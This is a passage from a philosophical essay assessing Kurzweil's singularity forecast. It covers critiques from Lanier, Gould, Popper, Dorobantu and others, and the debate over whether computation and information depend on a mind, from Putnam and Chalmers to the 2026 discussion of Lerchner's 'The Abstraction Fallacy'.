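Teilhard, at least as Wiley reads him, openly made all four claims: complexity and consciousness increase, a tendency built into evolution drives the increase, the process has an end, and it will reach that end. Kurzweil is harder to place because his language changes with the occasion. Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, said that the universe was "set up in an exquisitely specific way so that evolution could produce" people. His 2005 prologue presents the book as the story of the "destiny" of human-machine civilisation. In the 2024 sequel, he refers to whoever designed the rules of the universe, but puts "whoever" in quotation marks. Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, treats that word as a fatal admission that a mind came before any information. The quotation marks more likely show that Kurzweil didn't mean it literally.

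Some of this talk can be restated without purposes, as biologists can do when they say that wings are "for" flying. Kurzweil offers such a restatement in *The Six Epochs*. He says the laws of physics suit life remarkably well, and that one explanation is the anthropic principle, which holds that observers can only find themselves in a universe that permits them. This would explain why the past led to people without anyone having planned it. But it can't support predictions about the last epoch, in which intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe for computation, because nobody's existence today depends on that. Yet Kurzweil calls it the "ultimate destiny" of the universe and leaves open only how fast it will happen, which depends on whether anything can travel faster than light.

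In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil adds a value judgement. He writes that evolution moves "in a spiritual direction", towards greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love. People have described God as having these qualities without limit, he says, and evolution approaches that ideal but never reaches it. He approves of this direction, but his claim is still only that evolution has one. Someone who thought the same changes dreadful could agree with him about where evolution is heading.

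A looser philosophy of cosmic evolution holds that order can increase without leading to a fixed end. On this view, flows of energy let galaxies, living things and societies build up order locally while disorder increases overall. It attributes purposes only to people, not to the universe, and holds that ideals such as utopia or heaven influence history because people pursue them. It treats the singularity as another such ideal, whose outcome depends on what people do.

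| View | What rises | Cause | Goal | Is the end inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's law as he put it in 2004 | The rate of progress | Feedback | None | No end specified |
| Kurzweil's six epochs | The order of patterns | Feedback | A "destiny" | Yes, only the speed is open |
| Teilhard | Complexity and consciousness | A tendency within evolution | The Omega Point | Yes, as Wiley reads him |
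| Cosmic evolution without a fixed end | Order | Flows of energy | Only those people set | No |

### Predestination and the Rapture

Lanier objects mainly to the idea that the singularity is inevitable. He wrote that cybernetic eschatology shares a doctrine of historical predestination with some of history's worst ideologies. He compared it with Marxism, whose greatest crime, in his view, was claiming to be the only complete path to understanding life. The historian Bess makes a similar complaint in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He argues that Kurzweil, like Hegel and Teilhard, describes a universe that develops as an acorn grows into an oak, whereas Bess thinks the human future is frighteningly open.

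Kurzweil answered Lanier that the story of the 21st century has not yet been written and that he regards no particular story as inevitable. He claimed only that evolution will continue at its exponential pace. He insisted that the technology could bring either liberation or suffering, but this answers only half the charge, because he derives his dates from the pace. If the pace is certain, much of the story is certain too. His denial also fits badly with the "ultimate destiny" he wrote of in his book four years later.

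Other critics compare the singularity with the Rapture, the moment when, in some Christian teaching, God takes believers up to heaven. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, recalls the American evangelist Harold Camping, who announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011 and, when it didn't, recalculated the date as October. Davis says futurists behave similarly. Since the 1940s they have predicted machines as intelligent as people, usually about two decades ahead, and when a date passes they choose another.

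This is a fair description of the field's record, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil well. Since 1999 he has given 2029 as the date when a machine will pass the Turing test, and his date for the singularity, 2045, falls within the range of 2040 to 2050 that he gave Lanier in 2001. Wiley writes that Kurzweil moved the singularity from 2030 to 2045, but the later date is already in his 2005 book. Keeping to a date doesn't make it right, but it lets other people check whether it was.

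The forecast's resemblance to religion doesn't make it false. A warning that an asteroid will hit the Earth also sounds like the Book of Revelation, but astronomers would still check the orbit. The comparison is more useful as a warning about motives. Davis argues that a desire for immortality lies behind the enthusiasm for general AI, and people who badly want a conclusion tend to accept weak evidence for it. That is a good reason to check Kurzweil's data carefully, but once someone has done so, the motive gives no further reason to doubt the forecast.

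### Humanity as midwife

In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us* (2021), the theologian Dorobantu criticizes the goal itself. He says that in the stories told by Kurzweil and James Lovelock, humanity is only the midwife for the intelligence that will fill the universe. Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis that the Earth regulates itself like an organism, predicted in *Novacene* (2019) that electronic beings would think about 10,000 times as fast as people and eventually turn all matter into information. He thought they would probably keep humans around, much as people keep pets.

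Dorobantu's best argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilisations. If the universe favours intelligence, it should have produced many civilisations in 13.8 billion years, some far ahead of ours. Their machines should by now be visibly filling space, but astronomers see nothing of the kind. Kurzweil and Lovelock both answer that we are the first. Kurzweil admits that this is very improbable, but points out that some civilisation has to be first and that the lack of any sign of others suggests it is us. Dorobantu prefers the explanation of Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that intelligent life may be extraordinarily rare. But if it has arisen only once in so much space and time, producing it can hardly be the universe's purpose.

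I think this argument succeeds against the idea of a cosmic tendency towards intelligence. Earth's own history isn't evidence for such a tendency, because anyone who asks whether it exists must live on a planet where intelligence arose. The argument has little bearing on whether engineers on this planet will build superhuman machines by 2045, unless civilisations are common but usually perish at about our stage. That would make the forecast less likely to come true and would suggest that humanity is in danger.

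Dorobantu also invokes the second law of thermodynamics, according to which disorder in the universe as a whole increases. This point is weaker, because living things and refrigerators both create order in one place by producing more disorder elsewhere, and Kurzweil's machines could do the same.

Dorobantu then asks what a universe saturated with intelligence would be for. In Christian theology, God made the world so that people and God could meet in it. Kurzweil offers only more intelligence, which Dorobantu finds empty. Readers who don't believe in God can't use the Christian answer, but the comparison still shows a problem for Kurzweil, because goals ordinarily belong to someone. Teilhard can say whose goal the Omega Point is, while Kurzweil can only point to what some people want.

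Finally, Dorobantu worries that if filling the universe with intelligence were the highest good, a person's life might count only for what it contributed, and refusing to merge with machines might become a sin. He grants that neither Kurzweil nor Lovelock intends this. These conclusions also don't follow from the forecast, or even from the claim that the universe has a goal, since people could judge that goal terrible and resist it. The danger comes from the further claim that whatever evolution favours must be good, and Kurzweil comes close to this when he calls evolution's direction spiritual. Dorobantu still considers the acceleration of technology a valuable observation, though he suspects it is slower than Kurzweil says.

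### Gould's random walk

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised a different doubt in *Full House* (1996). He accepted that the most complex living things have become more complex since life began, but denied that anything pushes evolution that way. He argued that life started out about as simple as it can be, that lineages can move away from that minimum but not below it, and that a change towards complexity is no more likely than a change towards simplicity. If so, the complexity of the most complex organism will tend to rise because the range of complexity can spread in only one direction. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, who will end up in the gutter without ever heading for it.

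Suppose, for example, that 1,024 lineages start at level 0, the simplest possible. At each step, half of the lineages at every level move up by one and half move down by one, except that at level 0 the half that would move down stay where they are. After one step, 512 lineages are at level 0 and 512 at level 1. After two steps, 512 are at level 0, 256 at level 1 and 256 at level 2.

| Steps | Lineages at level 0 | Average level | Highest level |
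|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 384 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 6 | 320 | 1.53 | 6 |
| 8 | 280 | 1.82 | 8 |
| 10 | 252 | 2.08 | 10 |

The maximum and the average both rise at every stage, even though no lineage has any tendency to rise. Level 0 is still the most common level at the end. Gould thought life followed the same pattern, with bacteria remaining the typical organisms. As Clean Language's *has biological progress had too much to drink* explains, a list such as "bacteria, fern, dinosaurs, dog, man" includes only the record holders. Averages can mislead too, so one has to look at the whole range of variation.

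Lanier tended to side with Gould, who held that any arrow in evolution points towards diversity. Many of Lanier's colleagues thought it pointed towards more of something that they had trouble defining. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* that Gould had deliberately misrepresented other biologists as naive believers in progress. That complaint concerns Gould's honesty and, even if true, does not weaken his random-walk argument.

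The premise about equal chances is the one that could be false. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes the biologist Daniel McShea's distinction between two kinds of trend. In a driven trend, evolution actively selects for complexity, while a passive trend comes only from lopsided random drift. One of McShea's tests is whether the minimum complexity rises. A strong drive should raise it along with everything else, whereas in a passive trend the simplest forms stay about as simple as ever. Another test compares descendants with their ancestors in groups whose complexity is well above the lower limit.

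Weak drives are hard to detect. If 55% of the changes in the example went upwards instead of 50%, ten steps would leave 180 lineages at level 0 and an average level of 2.62, with the same maximum of 10. Somebody with twenty fossils could easily mistake one process for the other. But some trends do look driven. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* recounts that Gould dismissed Cope's rule, that animals tend to get bigger over time, as an effect of starting small. Two years after Gould's book, the palaeontologist John Alroy reported that new species of North American fossil mammals were about 9% heavier on average than older species of the same genus. *Passive and Driven Trends* reports that when simulated creatures with simple brains evolved, selection pushed complexity up in some conditions and held it steady in others.

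Computing easily passes McShea's test of the minimum. Kurzweil asked Lanier whether he really imagined that a calculating device from 1901, or even 1995, could compete on price-performance with the machines of 2001. Bacteria still flourish alongside dogs, but nobody sells new computers with the price-performance of 1995. The whole range has moved because engineers try to improve their designs and customers abandon the worse ones. Gould's argument therefore seriously weakens the biological part of Kurzweil's story but barely affects his price curves.

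Random spread also does not easily produce acceleration. With a fixed number of lineages, the highest level after 1,000 steps would be only about three times the highest level after 100. If the major events of evolution do come faster and faster, which is an empirical question, Gould's model would need an additional mechanism to explain it.

### Popper on trends and laws

A trend can stop even when something is driving it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper used this point as the basis for his attack on what he called historicism, the belief that studying history can reveal where it is going. His central argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already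 have discovered it. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

Popper's argument rules out describing a future invention in advance, but it doesn't obviously rule out estimating how much progress people will make. An insurer can forecast the number of deaths next year without knowing who will die. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that calculation will be ten times cheaper in ten years without knowing how engineers will achieve it.

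But the insurer relies on a large population in which each death makes little difference. The comparison works if the next gain in computing comes from thousands of small improvements. If the gain depends on one new technique that may not exist, the price estimate partly assumes that someone will discover it, and Popper's point applies again.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more damaging. A law of nature describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about a particular stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Popper thought that historicists typically forget the conditions and treat the trend as a law. The American historian Henry Adams is an early example. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how he began with the doubling of coal output, extended the pattern to human thought, and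 predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, Vinge similarly declared the singularity more certain than the processes that would bring it about, which he said could not yet be predicted and were "not important". On Popper's view, those processes matter most, because they are the conditions on which the trend depends.

Kurzweil's "law" is a trend in this sense. He effectively admitted this in 2006, when he conceded to Kelly that extending an exponential first requires an engineering check. With that check, his method is no longer historicist but an ordinary conditional forecast, which Popper allowed.

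Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks still charges Kurzweil with unscientific historicism, though Snooks himself proposes a more dynamic model of the same enormous stretch of history. Popper's argument also applies to anyone who is sure that the singularity won't happen, because that too is a prediction about the growth of knowledge. A cautious economist in 1935 who extrapolated from the slow productivity growth of calculating machines would not have predicted the computer.

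### Who decides?

Davis and the political scientists Fisher and Severini think that talk of inevitability does harm even before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. Davis argues that AI enthusiasts and pessimists both make the mistake of technological determinism, treating technology as a force that evolves on its own. People always develop technologies for a purpose, he says, so we should ask who is paying for general AI and who will benefit. His answer is that it extends the power of large corporations and their owners. Some of his supporting claims have aged badly. In 2021 he wrote that existing AI had no understanding of language and called general AI a distant possibility. But his question about who pays and who benefits applies whether general AI is near or far.

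Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong view, that AI is bound to transform society, from a weak view, that it is likely to. They attribute the strong view to Kurzweil and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weak view, because he makes the outcome depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. Fisher and Severini suspect that even his estimates were influenced by the strong view, since he relied on surveys of experts. In the survey they criticise, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. If people who already expected advanced AI were more likely to attend those conferences and answer the survey, their views were overrepresented in the results.

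These critics are right that the trend consists of human decisions, since the companies that buy AI chips could have spent their money on something else. But free choices can still be forecast reliably. Rush-hour traffic jams are predictable even though every driver decided to take the car. In his 1993 essay, Vinge attributes the race for superhuman machines to human choices, arguing that the advantage of getting there first is so great that people will do anything to get it. On this account, the outcome is likely because of what people want, and the technology need not be autonomous.

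Fisher and Severini accept that these pressures are immense and add that the belief that advanced AI is inevitable strengthens them. They write that if it does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors think it is. Lanier had said in 2000 that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". This is an odd objection to the forecast, because a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. If the critics are right about the effects of the belief, and the machines are technically possible, the belief's popularity is a reason to expect them sooner.

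The argument works well as an objection to inevitability, though. A race that depends on what its participants believe can slow down if they change their minds or reach an agreement they trust. Individual drivers can't end a traffic jam, but a city can reduce traffic by charging them to enter the centre. So the fact that something will probably happen doesn't imply that nobody can prevent it, and anyone who treats the two claims as the same gives decision-makers an undeserved excuse. Kurzweil told Lanier that our destiny is in our hands, which, if he meant it, implies that we can also control the exponential pace.

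### What the forecast needs

Kurzweil's predicted dates of 2029 and 2045 depend on a trend in one fairly narrow quantity, the capability that a fixed sum of money buys, and on a cause that will keep operating until then. His argument doesn't require progress to have a goal, and it can replace inevitability with a probability. A forecaster who gave the 2045 date a 60% chance would no longer be claiming that the singularity is destined, but the forecast would be just as useful to an investor or a government.

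The one legitimate use of the cosmic story in the argument is to supplement a short record. Dependable records of rapid progress in computing go back only about eighty years. If the same law had governed evolution for billions of years, it would be much more reasonable to trust it for another twenty. But that support is only as strong as the evidence that biology and computing follow the same law. If the rise of complex life was largely the passive spread Gould described, we can learn very little from life's history about the future price of chips, and Kurzweil has to rely on the eighty years of computing records.

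## Information and interpretation: the argument that data mean nothing without a mind

Kurzweil describes the history of the universe as a history of information that begins billions of years before anyone existed to interpret it. Lanier objects that information exists only because people experience it, so it can't be the basic material that people are made of. Philosophers have argued about similar claims since the 1980s, and the question of whether AI systems could be conscious revived the dispute in 2026. Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "information" for two different things.

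### One string, two readings

Take these sixteen bits:

0100100001101001

A program displays the bits 01001000 01101001 as "Hi" if it expects text in the usual code of eight bits per character, and as 18,537 if it expects a whole number. Nothing in the bits favours either reading.

The engineer Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information in a way that ignores what a message means. His measure depends only on which messages were possible and how likely each one was. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the average over all possible messages is

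H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

If all 65,536 sixteen-bit strings are equally likely, the string above carries 16 bits of Shannon information. If the receiver already knows that the message will be either "Hi" or "No", with equal chances, it carries one bit. If the receiver is already certain of the message, it carries none. Random noise carries the most Shannon information possible for its length.

Semantic information is information in the ordinary sense. It is about something and, unlike Shannon information, can be true or false. If a string reports that a stadium sold 18,537 tickets, the report may be wrong.

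Lanier became more careful about this distinction over time. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, an essay from the 1990s, he wrote that a universe without experience would contain no information. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), excerpted by Powell's as *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, he accepts that information related to entropy is real and doesn't depend on anyone's culture. A hard disk contains bits in this objective sense because its patterns are distinguishable, unlike the scrambled motions of heat. He compares stored information to a brick on a ledge, which has energy to release because it was lifted there. But he maintains that these bits mean nothing until someone experiences them.

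The later version of the argument is much easier to defend, and it weakens Kurzweil's position less. Patterns of atoms in the early universe can contain information in Shannon's sense even if no minds exist. But Kurzweil's "order" depends on purposes, which Shannon's measure does not cover, so he also needs to explain how purposes arise without minds.

### The Martian and the Macintosh

In his manifesto, Lanier doubted that Martians could necessarily tell a Macintosh from a space heater. The earlier essay contains the full argument behind this remark. Its title refers to philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no inner experience, and Lanier jokes that Daniel Dennett must be one. Combined with the later book, the argument runs like this:

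1. Physics can explain everything that a particular computer does without using the idea of a computer.
2. If physics can do without a kind of thing, that kind is objectively real only if some instrument could distinguish it from everything else.
3. No instrument could do this for computers. A detector general enough to recognise alien computers would find computers everywhere, even in a meteor shower.
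4. So computers exist only because people experience certain objects as computers.
5. The same is true of the meaning of the data in them.
6. So anyone who explains experience as computation, or as meaningful data, is explaining it by something that already depends on experience.

Lanier assumes in a note that his Martian's instruments can record the state of every transistor. Such a visitor would easily discover that a heater warms a coil while a Macintosh contains millions of tiny parts that switch one another on and off. Lanier's claim must therefore be that a Martian who knew all this still wouldn't have found a *computer*. He similarly argues that a virtual bullet doesn't exist unless a person recognises it as a picture of a bullet, whereas a real one kills whether or not anyone recognises it.

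Physics can do without computers, but this shows very little. It can also do without chemistry, as Lanier admits in another note, yet instruments detect chemicals. He suggests that things might exist to different degrees, with energy at the top, chemicals below it and computers further down. Computers rank below chemicals on the claim that no detector could find them, which rests mainly on the meteor shower example.

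### The meteor shower

Lanier aimed this thought experiment at people who believe that a mind is a program and that it doesn't matter what kind of computer runs it. It goes as follows:

1. A surgeon replaces your neurons one by one with silicon devices, and an engineer then replaces the devices with software. If nothing essential has changed, you are now a program, which is a long string of numbers.
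2. Somebody measures the paths of the meteors in a shower. The measurements are also a long string of numbers.
3. What a string does as a program depends on the computer that runs it. So search through all possible computers until you find one that runs the meteor data as a program equivalent to your brain. Other computers would run the same data as tax software or as a calculator of racetrack odds.
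4. Perhaps a brain needs surroundings, and more than a moment of existence. Then record more meteors and search for a computer that runs the data as your brain, other people's brains and their environment, for a whole lifetime.
5. Perhaps the computer does all the real work. Then search for a special computer, called Ralph. When Ralph runs the meteor data, the resulting program contains the brains, their environment and a simulated copy of Ralph, called Fred. Now there are two computers working on the same meteor shower, one that you built and one that you found in the data.
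6. Switch Ralph off. This has no effect on the meteors. A program can't tell whether anything is reading it, so if Fred and the brains were ever in the shower, they should be there even if nobody builds Ralph.

Anyone who has agreed to every step must accept that the meteor shower is full of minds. Lanier expects most people to refuse and to conclude that the shower computes only when an observer interprets it that way, which he thinks is also true of the Macintosh.

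He later changed the example to meet further objections. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, he begins with the positions of raindrops. He switches to their movements to answer the complaint that a list of positions does nothing, then to asteroids, which affect one another through gravity, to answer the complaint that raindrops don't affect one another. In a magazine column, *Jaron's World*, he imagines a shop that stocks every possible computer up to some enormous size. A customer tries data from a hailstorm on one machine after another and compares the results with a computer that already runs a copy of the customer's brain.

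Suppose the customer wants a program only 20 bits long, and each computer in the shop turns the hailstorm data into 20 bits that are effectively random. There are about a million possible results (2²⁰), so the customer should expect to try about a million computers. Telling somebody else which one worked would take a serial number of about 20 bits, which is as long as the program. A trillion-bit program would need a serial number of about a trillion bits. All the information about the brain comes from the choice of computer, so a string of zeros would have worked just as well as the hailstorm data.

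Lanier himself says it would feel like cheating to give the computer a table that converts the meteor data into your brain. But searching until the output matches your brain puts the same information into the machine, only more slowly. This also explains why Fred is gone when Ralph is off, since he was in the meteor data only as Ralph ran them.

The thought experiment does prove that a program has no function apart from a machine that can run it, and that instructions for one kind of chip are meaningless on another. But a functionalist, who thinks that what matters about a mind is what its parts do, can accept this and still say that a running computer is objectively different from a meteor shower.

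### A rock and a wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion without any search. He had done more than almost anyone to establish computational functionalism, the view that mental states are states of a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he turned against it with a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, which is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

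In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) works through the proof, which assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it. If we watch the rock for seven minutes, we can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on. We can then take a simple automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and define A as "the rock is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "the rock is in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The last column of the table adds a three-state automaton, which works equally well.

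| Minute beginning | State of the rock | As a two-state automaton | As a three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | X |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | Y |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | Z |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | X |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | Y |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | Z |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | X |

On these definitions, the rock follows both rules for the whole seven minutes. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, over any period. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that anything with the right behaviour also has the right internal states. If so, functionalism reduces to behaviourism, which defines minds by behaviour alone.

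The philosopher John Searle made a less formal claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall. But as the philosopher Preston explains, Searle considered it a more fundamental argument that computation is defined in terms of symbols, and that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. In The New York Review of Books, Searle described this as a natural extension of his Chinese room argument about whether running a program is enough for understanding. Lanier was disappointed to find that Searle had published a similar idea first, though he thought Searle left more room for some computers to exist objectively.

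Putnam's proof shows that people can always label a finite stretch of history so that it matches a finite run of a program, but they have to observe the history first. Nobody can use Searle's wall to write a letter, because finding the molecules that stand for the next word would require already knowing the word. If rocks and walls really did every calculation, calculation would be free and Kurzweil's price curves would measure nothing. Customers pay for chips because they can use them to answer questions that nobody has asked before.

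### What the rock would have done

Chalmers used this difference to define when a physical system implements an automaton. He argued that the system's states must reliably follow the automaton's rule, even in circumstances that never arise. The system must also have a physical counterpart for every state of the automaton, including those it never enters on a particular run.

Pressing a lamp's button turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and between presses it stays as it is. Suppose a child taps a rock at 12:02 and 12:05. Afterwards, someone can label the rock's states "on" and "off" so that the label changes at exactly those times. But if the child had also tapped at 12:03, the rock would have gone through different states. The labels don't cover those states, whereas anyone who understands the lamp knows what an extra press would have done.

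Chalmers then repaired Putnam's proof. Any object that contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) meets the stricter definition of implementation for every automaton without input. Chalmers attributed this result to the simplicity of the automata. Without input, they can only follow a fixed sequence of states, so they are far too simple to describe a mind.

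The problem is subtler for automata that take input. If an object also records all its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, one machine might always output zero, while another works out whether each input number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and a recorder added, the first machine also performs the second's calculation by this definition. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it without changing the kind of automaton.

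Chalmers proposed automata whose states consist of separate parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and each region must change in the right way depending on the others. Ten on–off parts have 1,024 combined states, and the ten regions must all respond correctly to every one of them. Labelling the states of a rock as a whole is therefore not enough to show that it implements such an automaton. Chalmers concludes that very few physical systems will have the right structure to implement a complicated automaton of this kind.

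This is a strong answer to Lanier's claim about detectors. An instrument that only watches may find computers everywhere, but a Martian who can change one part of the machine and see what happens to the rest can rule out nearly all of them. Lanier mentions a related objection, that a real computer doesn't have to know in advance what it will do. He mocks it for giving deterministic machines a mysterious free will. But a deterministic machine, such as a lamp, can respond differently to a different press without having free will.

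The same objection applies to the asteroids. They do affect one another, but if someone pushed one of them, the swarm would react according to gravity. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if this matched how your brain would react to the corresponding change.

The answer creates a problem for anyone who also believes that computation produces experience. Bishop (2002) argued in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that any open system still matches the record of a single run of a program over a limited time. Suppose a robot looks at a red square for ten minutes, and an engineer deletes, one at a time, all the instructions that this run never uses. The robot's behaviour doesn't change, so it is hard to believe that its experience fades. By the end, though, only a fixed sequence is left, which a rock can also match.

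Lanier also raised a version of this problem when he asked whether people recorded on a disk would have their experiences again if a processor merely replayed the recording. Chalmers acknowledged a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin and said it deserved a full discussion. Deleting the unused instructions clearly changes what the robot computes, but it is much less clear that the deletion could change what the robot feels. This is a problem for computational theories of experience, but not for the existence of computers.

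### Digits and heat

In *Physical Computation* (2015), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes a computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. On his account, the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism determines which physical conditions count as the same digit. In a chip, for example, 4.8 and 5.1 volts are the same digit if both open the next switch.

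A machine's function depends on what its makers and users want, which is why a Macintosh has the function of computing and a space heater that of heating. Lanier is therefore partly right that "computer" is a human category, as "corkscrew" is too. People decide what a corkscrew is for, but whether it can remove a cork doesn't depend on interpretation. Similarly, people decide that a machine's job is to add, but they can't make it add correctly by reinterpreting it, unless they do the sums themselves and change the labels each time.

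Some defenders of information appeal instead to heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, in the sense of resetting a memory to zero whichever of two states it was in, must release at least

E = k · T · ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 a group led by Antoine Bérut and Eric Lutz measured heat approaching this limit when they reset a one-bit memory made from a tiny bead in a laser trap.

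Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the heat released when a bit is erased, supports the physical kind of information that Lanier came to accept. It doesn't account for meaning, since the minimum is the same whether the bit belongs to a love letter or a tax return. It doesn't identify computers either, because real chips give off far more heat than the minimum, and a Martian with only a thermometer would still confuse a Macintosh with a space heater.

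### Meaning without a reader

None of these accounts explains how data come to be *about* anything. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain this through reliable connections in nature. He held that a signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes it certain. Tree rings carried information about a tree's age before anybody counted them, because a tree adds one each year. On his account, the measurements of the meteor shower are about meteors and carry no information about your brain, because your brain had no influence on them.

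Meaning also has to allow for mistakes, and a signal that guarantees the truth can't be mistaken. Dretske later discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from oxygen that would poison them. Near a bar magnet, or south of the equator, the same mechanism can lead them up into the oxygen and kill them. The magnet still indicates the direction of the local magnetic field correctly, so there is a mistake only if the signal meant something about oxygen.

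Ruth Millikan, whose main book on the subject is *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), decides such cases by looking at whatever uses the signal. The bacteria's ancestors survived because following the magnet took them to water without oxygen, so the signal means that such water lies in that direction, and it is false when it leads to oxygen. This standard for truth comes from evolution and does not depend on anyone interpreting the signal.

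Lanier imagines aliens who can see every neuron in a human brain and still fail to discover language, because they sort the world differently. They might put a real chair and a thought of a chair into the same category. But he allows that they could notice the connection between chairs and certain brain states. Dretske's theory starts from that connection, which would exist even if the aliens ignored it.

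The best-known objection to theories based on history comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of him by chance. The copy would talk just as he did, but Millikan's theory implies that its words would at first mean nothing because it has no history, and she accepts this. Many people find that absurd, because the copy could get home as well as Davidson could.

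These theories also deliberately leave out experience. A bacterium's magnet can mislead it even if the bacterium experiences nothing. Lanier says that bits can mean something only when someone experiences them, so he would presumably say the bacterium has only a useful mechanism. The two sides therefore disagree about what "meaning" is. Biology can produce meaning without a conscious reader if meaning is something that guides behaviour and can be wrong. If meaning has to be felt, the claim that data mean nothing without a mind is true by definition rather than a discovery about computers.

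| Reply | What it rescues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Computation: a rock doesn't run every program | What the computation is about |
| Piccinini | Computation, including what counts as a digit | Meaning, and the role of people in giving artefacts their functions |
| Landauer | Physical information | Computation and meaning |
| Dretske | Signals that are about something | How a signal can be wrong |
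| Millikan | Meaning that can be wrong | Experience, and things without a history |

### The mapmaker dispute of 2026

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, is the most discussed recent restatement of the case against computers. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), readers downloaded the paper 28,304 times in six weeks, and Lerchner says it doesn't represent his employer's views.

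Lerchner accepts more physical structure than Lanier did. He agrees that a transistor settles into stable states, such as 5 volts, without anybody's help. He adds the premise that these states become symbols only when someone assigns them to a finite alphabet, and he calls this agent the mapmaker. The mapmaker needs concepts, and concepts come from experience, as the concept of red comes from seeing red things. So consciousness has to exist before computation does, and computation can't produce it. Lerchner thinks an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, never because of its program.

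He illustrates the point with a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series represents a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, and nothing about the voltages favours one interpretation over the others.

The example shows that names are arbitrary, but Lerchner wants to show that digits are too. He says the computation omits a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, a real physical event, because the mapmaker has chosen to treat the two voltages as one symbol. In a working chip, however, the next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way, and would continue to do so if every engineer died. Piccinini uses "digits" to mean groups of states that the rest of the machine responds to alike, and these groups lie between stable states and named symbols. Conscious people had to design the chip, as they have to design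 bridges, but neither a chip nor a bridge needs anyone's concepts to keep working.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop this reply by separating three things that scientists do when they describe a system:

- They give its states names, such as "1" or "Beethoven". Names are arbitrary, and no experiment could show that one is wrong.
- They decide where the system ends, which quantities to track and which interventions to consider. This takes judgement, but a choice can turn out to be wrong, because it may predict effects that don't occur.
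- They choose how much detail to include. Once the earlier decisions are in place, Ma and Kanai say, the system's own responses can settle this. One method is to pick the level at which interventions reveal most about what the system will do next.

They then propose two requirements for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. It must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables, and it must come from parts that constrain one another in a way an experimenter can detect by changing one of them. A strip of two metals that bends as it warms meets the first requirement but has too little internal organisation to meet the second. A giant table of stored answers also fails, even if its answers match those of a thinking person.

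*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) gives a similar test in mathematical form. A set of labels doesn't define a computation if two physical states with the same label can develop into states with different labels. If some of the states called "on" switch off after a press and others don't, "on" isn't a state of any well-defined machine. Labels can fail this test, so choosing them can't be pure interpretation.

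Lanier anticipated this kind of reply. In a note to the zombie essay, he considers defining a computer as whatever abstract machine best fits, or most efficiently explains, a piece of the universe. He objects that finding the best fit would be an unlimited search, like asking an algorithm for the best possible scientific theory, but this shows only that the answer may be hard to find. His other objection, that somebody still has to choose the piece of the universe, has held up better. Ma and Kanai admit that their result is independent of observers only after scientists have settled the boundary and the interventions.

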